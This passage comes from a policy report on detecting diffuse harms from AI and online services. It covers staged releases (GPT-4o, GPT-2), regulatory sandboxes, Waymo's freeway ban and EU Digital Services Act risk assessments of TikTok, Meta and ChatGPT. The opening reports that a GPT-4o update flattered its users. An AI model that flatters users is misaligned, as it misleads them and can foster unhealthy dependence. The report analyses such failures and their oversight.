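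After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. This was probably its most important change, because it gave more weight to the kind of misgivings the company had overridden. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates, and let interested users try some versions early. Early access may not help much with diffuse harm, since volunteers are rarely typical users. The company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback, but this may not reveal dependence, since people who depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

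OpenAI recognized the flattery problem within two days of the full release because anyone could see it in a screenshot. If an update had instead left people slightly lonelier after six months, screenshots would not have shown it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released four versions of increasing size, in February, May, August and November. Each stage gave the public a stronger model, rather than giving the same model to more people.

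Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staff monitored websites and forums during GPT-2's staged release, choosing ones where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate movements. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical knowledge, but no direct misuse. Outside researchers studied bias, ways to detect the model's text, and readers' reactions. In an experiment at Cornell, people found hand-picked fake news from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the rate was about 75%, similar to the rate for real New York Times articles.

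The nine months gave researchers time to do this work, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out misuse by skilled groups such as state-backed propagandists. Public forums also could not show whether machine-written text was gradually changing what readers believed. A company also does not always control the timing of its stages. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and intended to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days, while research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

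### How regulatory sandboxes work

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the trial and can stop it. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with other countries, by August 2, 2027. The deadline was a year earlier until lawmakers moved it in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets out the procedure:

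1. The company and the authority agree on a plan with a time limit.
2. The authority advises the company and supervises its tests, which may take place in real-world conditions. It can suspend them if nothing else would adequately reduce a significant risk.
3. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people.
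4. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that its product complies with the law.
5. Each year, the authority reports on incidents and lessons learned and, where relevant, recommends changes to the rules.

Companies use a sandbox before they put a product on the market, so there is no large population of users to study. The law's stated aims are mainly legal certainty, innovation, easier market access and better-informed regulation. The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox, but smaller companies get priority, and population-wide effects are more likely to come from companies that already have hundreds of millions of users.

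Utah's sandbox is further along. The state opened its AI policy office in July 2024, according to Government Technology, and the office can relax rules for individual companies by agreement. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists three such agreements by January 2026. They cover ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers; a tool for diagnosing dental conditions; and Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions.

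The Doctronic pilot runs for 12 months under an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the pilot to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. The AI can renew a prescription for up to 90 days but cannot start a new one. Doctronic said at the launch that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026).

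About three months in, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published early findings in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports from Doctronic and had heard of no serious safety incidents. When the AI and a clinician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and the update does not include the number of patients who took part.

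The pilot has also raised questions about the rules themselves. In April 2026, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter to the state about the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026; Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Clinicians responsible for medical licensing said the pilot had blindsided them (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should need access to patients' existing health records. A small pilot is a good way to discover that rules need to address such questions.

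Doctronic's pilot is much less suited to discovering diffuse harms than bad renewals. At the three-month point, a clinician still had to authorize every renewal, so the state could find bad ones by comparing the AI's decisions with the clinician's. But suppose easier renewals lead people to visit their doctors less often, and doctors therefore notice high blood pressure or depression later. The state could detect this only by following these patients and similar ones who renewed in the usual way, probably for years. The main benefit Doctronic hopes for is just as diffuse. Its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that people's failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and a 12-month pilot in one state could hardly show a change in that figure.

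Experience in finance also suggests that sandboxes mainly improve relations between regulators and companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2020 OECD report that found sandboxes may help authorities talk to companies entering a market. A World Bank study of financial technology confirmed such benefits, but warned that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh them. Neither finding is about long-term effects on customers.

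So neither the EU's design nor Utah's prescription pilot is likely to detect a population-level harm. The ElizaChat agreement comes closest to offering a way to look for one, because researchers could compare students at schools with and without the app. They would need many schools, just as a regional trial needs many regions. A more realistic use of a sandbox would be to test monitoring methods, such as a questionnaire about dependence or a way to share chat logs privately, before a law required every company to use them.

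### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Driverless cars are a better example of staged permission because crashes are easy to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before expanding. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. They were in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, which is 82% below the estimated rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. About 3 crashes involved serious injuries or deaths, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

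These figures come from Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the work. US safety regulators require reports of driverless crashes, and Waymo publishes a list of the reports it used. The company raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of such crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024. It found that Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover more miles and a different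 kind of crash, so both results may be right.

The evidence is weaker for deaths because Waymo had not quite driven the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock would require even of a fleet with no deaths. The company's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, where California intervened.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the June recall report lists more than a dozen such incidents. Service resumed later that year, but on November 5 three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

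California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in an incident on Route 101. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Before freeway service can resume in California, the company must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

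The DMV acted on a few near misses without waiting for a crash. Waymo's overall crash record was good, but a car driving among construction workers is close enough to causing a familiar kind of injury that the near misses justified action. The DMV could also withdraw permission for freeways while still allowing the cars on city streets. Its earlier restrictions had not solved the problem, but it found this out quickly because the cars made the same visible mistake again.

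Regulators have no equally clear near miss for emotional dependence. A user who talks to a chatbot every night may be harmfully dependent on it or may simply enjoy it. Crash counts would also fail to capture any diffuse harm from driverless cars, such as people walking less because taxis had become cheap.

### What a staged release needs to inform a decision

A company or regulator can base a decision on a staged release if the release has a comparison group, a specified outcome to measure, a stopping rule and someone with the authority to stop it. The cases differ most in their stopping rules and in who, if anyone, has that authority.

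| Case | Comparison group | Named outcome | Stopping rule | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users of the old version | Approval and use | None specific to flattery | OpenAI |
| GPT-2 | None for misuse | Signs of misuse | No fixed level of misuse | OpenAI, before each stage |
| Utah prescription pilot | Clinicians judging the same requests | Disagreements and safety incidents | State may require changes if risks appear | Utah's AI office |
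| Waymo in California | Human drivers, on city streets only | Crashes and dangerous driving | Finding of an imminent hazard | California's DMV |

OpenAI could test whether an update made people more dependent on ChatGPT by giving the update to a random group of users for at least a month while another random group stayed on the old version. It could then ask both groups whom they would choose to talk to about a personal problem. If about 30% of people on the old version would choose the AI, a study with 33,000 answers from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point.

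The company would need to decide beforehand how large a rise would stop the rollout and what to do if the result were unclear, for example because too few people answered. Otherwise, a product team under pressure to launch could treat missing evidence as good news. A sensible default would be to hold the rollout at its current size until better data arrived.

The decision to stop a release should not belong to whoever most wants it to go ahead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, recommends a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. Under this proposal, auditors would have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. A law could also let such a board halt a release. The DMV was able to restrict Waymo within a week of the November incidents because the company needed a state permit to operate,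 whereas OpenAI needed no outside approval to update GPT-4o for 500 million people.

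## Carrying out and judging a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act

TikTok can change what its feed recommends in Europe without a permit. But every year, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to study the harm their services might do, reduce it, pay for an outside audit and publish the results. These reports give a fair idea of what AI companies might produce if a law required them to assess diffuse harms themselves.

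### The yearly cycle

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) groups systemic risks into four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; and a mixed group that includes public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being. Emotional dependence would fall into the last group. Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so a company cannot wait for proof of harm before it starts assessing a risk.

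The cycle runs as follows:

1. The European Commission designates a service as very large once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The strictest duties begin four months later.
2. Under Article 34, the company assesses the risks that come from the design of its service, from how the service works and from how people use it. It has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
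3. Under Article 35, the company adopts "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might change its recommendation system or its default settings.
4. Under Article 37, the company pays an independent organization to audit its compliance each year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.
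5. Under Article 42, the company sends the assessment and the audit to regulators and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public version.
6. Under Article 40, regulators can demand data to check compliance, and researchers whom a national regulator has approved can obtain data to study systemic risks.
7. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings, demand internal documents and issue preliminary findings. The company can reply. The Commission can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which for a company with $100 billion in turnover would be $6 billion.

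A case can also end without a fine if the company makes binding commitments, as TikTok did after the Commission criticized its public advertisement archive in May 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency*, the company agreed to show each advertisement in full and to update the archive faster. Because the archive is public, anyone can check whether TikTok has kept these commitments.

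The duty to assess a feature before launch is the Act's closest equivalent to a pre-deployment threshold, but it is much weaker. The Act sets no result the feature must achieve, and the company does not have to wait for anyone's approval. The company is also the first to judge whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact. If it adjusted its ranking system slightly every week, it might never launch anything that seemed critical on its own. Similarly, the flattery in GPT-4o may have come from a combination of changes.

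The public sees the results late. The Commission designated TikTok on April 25, 2023, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), so TikTok's duties began that August, but platforms published their first reports only in November 2024. As of December 2025, KPMG (2026) still found no published audit report for the shopping platform Temu or the pornography site XNXX, which the Commission had both designated in mid-2024. Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* keeps copies of the risk reports and tracks any changes companies later make to them.

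### TikTok's rating for repeated videos

TikTok's "For You" feed selects videos partly based on what a user has watched and liked, so someone who lingers on a video about dieting will see more videos like it. TikTok calls similar videos that may become harmful when people see them repeatedly "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company assessed this risk in its 2025 report.

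TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules. This is very close to a pure diffuse harm, since a moderator could not prevent it by removing any single video. But the company gave one set of ratings to a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks," which combined this risk with spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and, for users aged 13 to 17, dangerous challenges.

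| What TikTok rated | Meaning | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Medium-High |
| Probability | How likely it is | Likely |
| Inherent risk | Severity and probability combined, before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Residual risk | What remains after safeguards | Medium |

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) describes how TikTok arrived at such ratings in its 2024 report. For severity, TikTok considered how many people in the EU the harm would affect, whether it would reach beyond individuals to society, what kind of harm it was and who would suffer it. For probability, it considered likelihood and "historical volume." Past volume is useful for things a company already counts, such as videos that break its rules, but it is a poor guide to harms that no one has counted. TikTok's severity scale left out whether the damage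 could be repaired, which X and Google considered.

A single rating for the whole category hides differences within it. The residual rating of "Medium" could mean that dangerous challenges had nearly disappeared while long runs of videos about sadness were as common as ever. It also combines the risk to adults with the risk to 13-year-olds.

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, is software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on themes that might become a problem. Isola points out that the company did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok wrote only that it adjusts its tolerance in light of the latest information, so a reader cannot tell whether it takes three videos about weight loss or 30 to trigger the software.

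The evidence for the "Medium" rating was weaker still. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola explains, dispersion works on videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals doesn't measure how often people see a fifth video on the same theme. A platform could remove 99% of the videos that break its rules on self-harm while a 15-year-old spends an evening watching 200 permitted videos, 150 of them about feeling hopeless. If dispersion cut the 150 to 5, the removal rate would not change.

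Counting total views of permitted videos on a theme would not be enough either. If 2% of all videos watched are about weight loss, every user might be seeing two in every 100, or one user in 50 might be seeing nothing else. To measure repeated exposure, a company has to count views per user. It could report, for example, the share of 13-to-17-year-olds for whom a single sensitive theme made up more than a quarter of the week's videos.

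TikTok appears to have been able to measure how well its safeguard worked. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing what the two groups watched would have shown how well the changes worked. One member of the control group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not prove that the videos caused his death, but a company that withholds a safeguard to test it should decide beforehand whom to exclude from the control group and when to end the experiment.

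TikTok's report gave adoption figures for the tools that users control themselves, such as screen-time limits, but these figures do not show whether the tools helped. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the European reports of TikTok and Meta with internal documents that emerged from US lawsuits, and found that often fewer than 2% of minors used the companies' main safety tools. TikTok's leadership had also set a "guardrail" under which new screen-time tools could at first reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. The company therefore had a numerical stopping rule for these tools, but the rule protected the time people spent on TikTok. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs, so the companies may have better evidence that is not yet public.

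### The Commission's finding against TikTok

In a notice of November 6, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission criticized both TikTok's safeguards and its assessment of this risk. It was the Commission's third preliminary finding against the company that year. The first, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerned features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, and the second concerned the protection of minors.

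Martin reports that the Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Investigators chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said investigators had not really needed access to the exact algorithm.

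*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to change its feed. The company would have to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and make its controls easier to find. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives people direct and intuitive control over what they see. The company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision.

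Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, partly because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. A sample of 20,000 videos can also show what the feed recommends without showing how this affects people's mental health. But the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made teenagers ill. The Act requires TikTok to examine foreseeable risks diligently and adopt measures that work, so a careless assessment is itself a breach. TikTok therefore remains responsible for studying long-term effects after release.

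The Act's general wording also lets the Commission act on harms that lawmakers never named. In the case about autoplay and scrolling, the Commission is relying on the general duties in Articles 34 and 35 because the Act does not prohibit or define addictive design, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The drawback is that companies learn what counts as an adequate assessment only when the Commission tells them that theirs was inadequate. TikTok, for example, had no published limit to consult on how many videos about weight loss are too many.

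### Whether the reports improve from year to year

A yearly cycle is useful mainly if each round improves on the last. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the advocacy groups Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), compares the reports that companies published in November 2024 with those from November 2025. It examines only their assessments of risks to public debate and elections. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X in both rounds, and LinkedIn only in the second.

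Liberties and EPD judged the reports on four points:

- whether the company examined its own design, such as its ranking system, as a possible cause of harm
- whether it considered public debate in general, or only disinformation around elections
- whether outsiders could tell if its safeguards worked
- whether it explained who did the assessment and how outside advice had changed it

They found no real progress and described the second round as "consolidation rather than a step in a learning process." Companies still blamed most risks on bad actors and treated their own ranking systems as neutral. The companies listed many safeguards but gave no starting figures, measured outcomes or comparisons with alternatives. On a five-step scale from "very weak" to "very strong," Meta scored "very weak" for whether outsiders could judge its safeguards, and Google and LinkedIn scored "weak." Meta's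 reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users.

These scores are the judgments of two groups that want stronger regulation, and one subject may not be typical of the rest. But their central complaint is easy to verify by checking whether a report contains a starting figure. Other reviewers found similar problems in other areas. ECNL (2026), a civil society organization, could not work out why TikTok had rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" in its third year. A commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute on the first round found that Snap devoted seven pages to physical and mental well-being but mostly discussed harmful content. Snap did not consider how its own features, such as one that recommended adults to minors as contacts, might contribute to harm.

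Companies might have learned what to improve from the regulators' yearly reports. Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks each year, along with best practices for reducing them. The Board published its first report on November 18, 2025. Watolla criticizes it for summarizing what companies and civil society groups had written without comparing how common each risk was across services or countries. It also listed safeguards without judging whether they worked. Watolla also argues that the Board covered only risks that had already materialized, but the sentence Watolla cites, in which the Board says it is not giving an overview of such risks, seems to mean almost the opposite. Liberties and EPD worry that companies may take the Board's restraint as a sign that small procedural improvements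 are enough.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines for its second report, dated July 1, 2026. It sorted some safeguards by type of service, so readers can see which matter for social media and which for online shops. It also noted concerns about AI chatbots and the mental well-being of minors. The Board again declined to call any practice "best" or even "good," and stated that nothing in the report was guidance on how to comply. It hopes to identify best practices in later editions.

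There is a decent argument for this caution, because if the Board had praised dispersion in 2025, TikTok could have quoted the praise in its defense a year later. The Board could avoid that problem by recommending measurements instead of safeguards. For example, it could ask every video platform to report how many users see long runs of similar videos, without endorsing any platform's way of reducing them.

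The most serious evidence that the cycle can repeat without reducing a risk comes from the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a press release of December 3, 2026, about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission preliminarily found that millions of these advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU. Many used AI-generated or altered images of public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. According to the Commission, Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. It also said Meta had failed to adapt its methods for detecting fake accounts that post scams in bulk, or to give users adequate tools to report them.

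Meta firmly rejects the findings and says it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), citing the Associated Press. A risk that stays the same for four years does not prove that a company did nothing, since scammers also improve their methods. Neither side can easily settle this without a figure for how many scams would have reached users if Meta had done less.

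Meta had recognized the problem. Watolla notes that its 2024 assessments added a category for deceptive and misleading behavior, which none of the Act's four areas names. The weakness was apparently in what happened after Meta identified the risk. This is discouraging for diffuse harms, which are harder to govern than scams. Scam victims lose a definite sum of money and often complain, and national regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria passed complaints on to the Commission. People who have gradually become dependent on a chatbot would send far fewer complaints.

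Regulators seem to have learned more from the cycle than companies have. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement, such as viewing time. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

### The objection that companies define their own risks

In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that the Act's broad terms give companies wide discretion to decide what counts as a risk and how to respond. Nobody has a neutral definition of harm to "civic discourse," for example, so the company that drafts the risk assessment has a large influence on the later debate. Regulators, researchers and campaigners depend on the company's data to challenge its assessment. They also have far less money than companies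 do, which can favor the critics they find easiest to work with.

Besides dishonest reporting, Griffin worries that treating a conflict of interests as a technical risk makes small fixes seem natural. For example, a "not interested" button looks like a sensible response if the "risk" is that some people see too many sad videos, but it doesn't address whether a company should choose videos by how long they hold people's attention.

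The published reports support much of this. X described itself as a service that bad actors misuse, just as they misuse its competitors. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta organized its 2025 assessments around 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams and policies. This helps Meta decide who should fix each problem, but it can easily leave out a harm that no team is responsible for.

Companies also choose their own scales. Watolla found severity scales with three, four and five levels in the 2024 reports, while Google used none. Before accounting for safeguards, Facebook placed child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and intellectual property infringement in tier 2. After accounting for them, it placed all three in tier 2. By these ratings, safeguards made no difference to intellectual property infringement, and the remaining problem of child sexual abuse material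 was no more severe than that of intellectual property infringement. Either claim might be defensible, but readers can't check them from the ratings alone.

An independent audit should correct some of this, although the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Act tries to keep the auditor from favoring the company. The fee cannot depend on the result, the auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and the same organization cannot audit a company for more than ten years in a row.

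The lack of a common standard is probably a bigger problem than the fee. Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but there is no equivalent rule for when repeated exposure to sad videos is a "Medium" risk. An auditor can therefore confirm that TikTok followed its own method without being able to judge whether the method was any good. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that platforms and auditors each took their own approach in the first round and reported few measurements.

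Defenders of the Act reply that companies know their products best. A regulator that wrote the list of risks itself, from outside, might miss risks that only a company's engineers had noticed. TikTok did identify repeated exposure as a risk, and the Commission could then ask why the company had not studied it properly. However, this gives other companies a reason to be less candid, because an honest description of a risk may be used as evidence against them. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating a risk that a company reports early, with data, more leniently than one it leaves out, much as US aviation regulators do for pilots.

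Griffin also discusses another reply, that the threat of a fine turns a risk to the public into a risk to the business. A company that cares little about its users' sleep may still want to avoid a fine of 6% of its turnover. But the business risk is that regulators will find the assessment inadequate, and a company can reduce that risk by writing a more polished document. The threat therefore works best if regulators measure the harm themselves.

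The TikTok investigation suggests that risk regulation can require more than minor changes, provided that the Commission confirms its finding and any court challenge fails. The Commission tested the feed without relying on TikTok's description of it, and asked the company to change how it chooses videos, which goes well beyond adding a button. One official said that the case addressed a business model built primarily on engagement.

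Outsiders can also contest a company's account. Griffin mentions alliances with sympathetic officials, media campaigns and lawsuits. Lawsuits have been especially productive so far. Chapman and Steinberg found that internal studies at Meta and TikTok had classified millions of American minors as showing "problematic use" or "objectively harmful usage." Meta had also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. These figures came out only through American courts. The companies' European assessments contained little data of this kind, although a good assessment needs it. Approved researchers may be able to obtain similar data under Article 40 if they know what to ask for.

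### What a sound assessment contains

The best assessment of a diffuse harm would let a skeptical reader work out the rating independently. Part of the list below comes from Liberties and EPD's questions about public debate, and most of the rest is based on the problems with TikTok's report.

1. Each rating covers one harm and one group of people. Repeated exposure to videos about dieting among 13-to-17-year-olds should not share a rating with dangerous challenges, or with adults' screen time.
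2. The company examines its own design as a possible cause, including how it ranks content, what it sets as the default and what it rewards staff for increasing.
3. It measures the harm, or the exposure that leads to it, for each user. It reports how many people are at the extreme as well as the average.
4. It gives a figure from before the safeguard and one from after, ideally with a comparison group. Where it found no effect, it states the smallest effect it could have detected.
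5. It reports how many people use each optional tool and what happens to those who do. If fewer than 2% of minors turn a tool on, the tool cannot do much for the other 98%.
6. It explains why it chose this safeguard over stronger ones, and discloses any limit on how far a safeguard may reduce use of the product.
7. It includes internal research that points the other way. If staff have classified a million users as having a problem, that number belongs in the assessment.
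8. It uses the same measures as last year. If the method has changed, it gives results from both methods so that readers can tell a real improvement from a new way of counting.
9. It shows what outside experts and affected users advised, and what the company changed as a result.
10. It names a level at which the company will strengthen the safeguard or withdraw the feature, and a date for checking.

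Not every company could do all of this in the first year. Measuring exposure by theme requires software that recognizes the theme, and such software makes mistakes. Some results might also help people evade the safeguards, so the full results may have to go only to regulators and auditors.

The Commission could ask for much of this without a new law. Article 35 lets it issue guidelines on how to reduce particular risks, and it has already done so for election interference. Guidelines on repeated exposure could specify one standard measure, such as the share of minors who see long runs of videos on the same sensitive theme. Auditors could then check each platform's figure, and readers could compare TikTok's with Instagram's and with TikTok's own from the year before.

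## Which AI services and harms the Digital Services Act reaches

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot subject to the yearly assessments and audits that TikTok and Meta already undergo. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Act's category of mental well-being seems to cover emotional dependence, but the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and people who confide in a chatbot are rarely searching the web.

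### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT searches the web to answer some prompts, so the Commission called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act had already described how a chatbot can provide a search engine, by searching the web and combining what it finds into a single answer (cited in Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*).

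OpenAI publishes its EU user figures every six months. ChatGPT search averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026, the latest figure available when the Commission made its decision. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, 54% more than a year earlier. These figures exclude people who use ChatGPT but never its search function.

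The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this might have suited OpenAI, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload and the label would have implied that ChatGPT's replies are somebody else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse wanted the Commission to call ChatGPT both a platform and a search engine. Their best evidence is custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for any registered user. Custom GPTs resemble other content that people post online, but without precise user numbers, outsiders can't tell whether they would reach 45 million users by themselves.

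The search label also has a weakness. The legal scholar Marco Bassini explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the Act applies to intermediaries, which are supposed to stay neutral toward other people's content. A chatbot writes most of its output itself. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata similarly doubted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT fit any of the Act's three basic categories. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, and OpenAI could use these arguments to do the same.

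### Whether the duties extend to ordinary chat

ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, according to a 2025 figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. If the Act covers only those queries, more than half of what people ask falls outside it. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should fall under the Act but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

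The case for broader coverage depends on Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems." Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think chat could qualify as a related system but leave the question open. The text of the European Commission's decision might answer it, but on November 6 the Commission still listed it as not yet available. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two.

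Snapchat is a precedent for the narrow reading because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, the Commission designated it for its social networking and not for its messaging. But Snapchat's private messages come from users' friends, whereas ChatGPT writes its own replies whether or not it has searched. ChatGPT also switches search on and off automatically, so a single conversation could move in and out of the law's scope without the user noticing. OpenAI would have trouble separating the replies that use search from those that don't. The broad reading therefore seems stronger, although OpenAI can reasonably answer that the Commission counted only search users when it applied the threshold.

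Whether an assessment covers only search matters a great deal for emotional dependence. Suppose a 16-year-old asks ChatGPT about the side effects of an antidepressant, and it searches medical websites. An assessment limited to search would have to consider whether such answers are safe, but it could ignore the next three months, in which the teenager comes back every night to talk and stops seeing friends. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require safeguards for well-being inside the app, perhaps including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk. These safeguards would do little good if they worked only during searches.

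Bassini also points to a rule that services with recommendation systems must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Nobody has yet decided when a chatbot "recommends" something, but if one that tailors its replies to past conversations counts as a recommendation system, OpenAI would have to offer a version of ChatGPT without that tailoring.

The designation also gives outside researchers new rights. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to be able to investigate ChatGPT in the same way. Without special approval, however, researchers can get only public data, and most conversations with ChatGPT are private. A study of dependence would need approved access to those conversations, and OpenAI might refuse to give it if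 it thinks the Act covers only search.

If OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT takes as long to appear as the first platforms' reports did, the public will not see it until around April 2028.

### Grok's absence from X's reports

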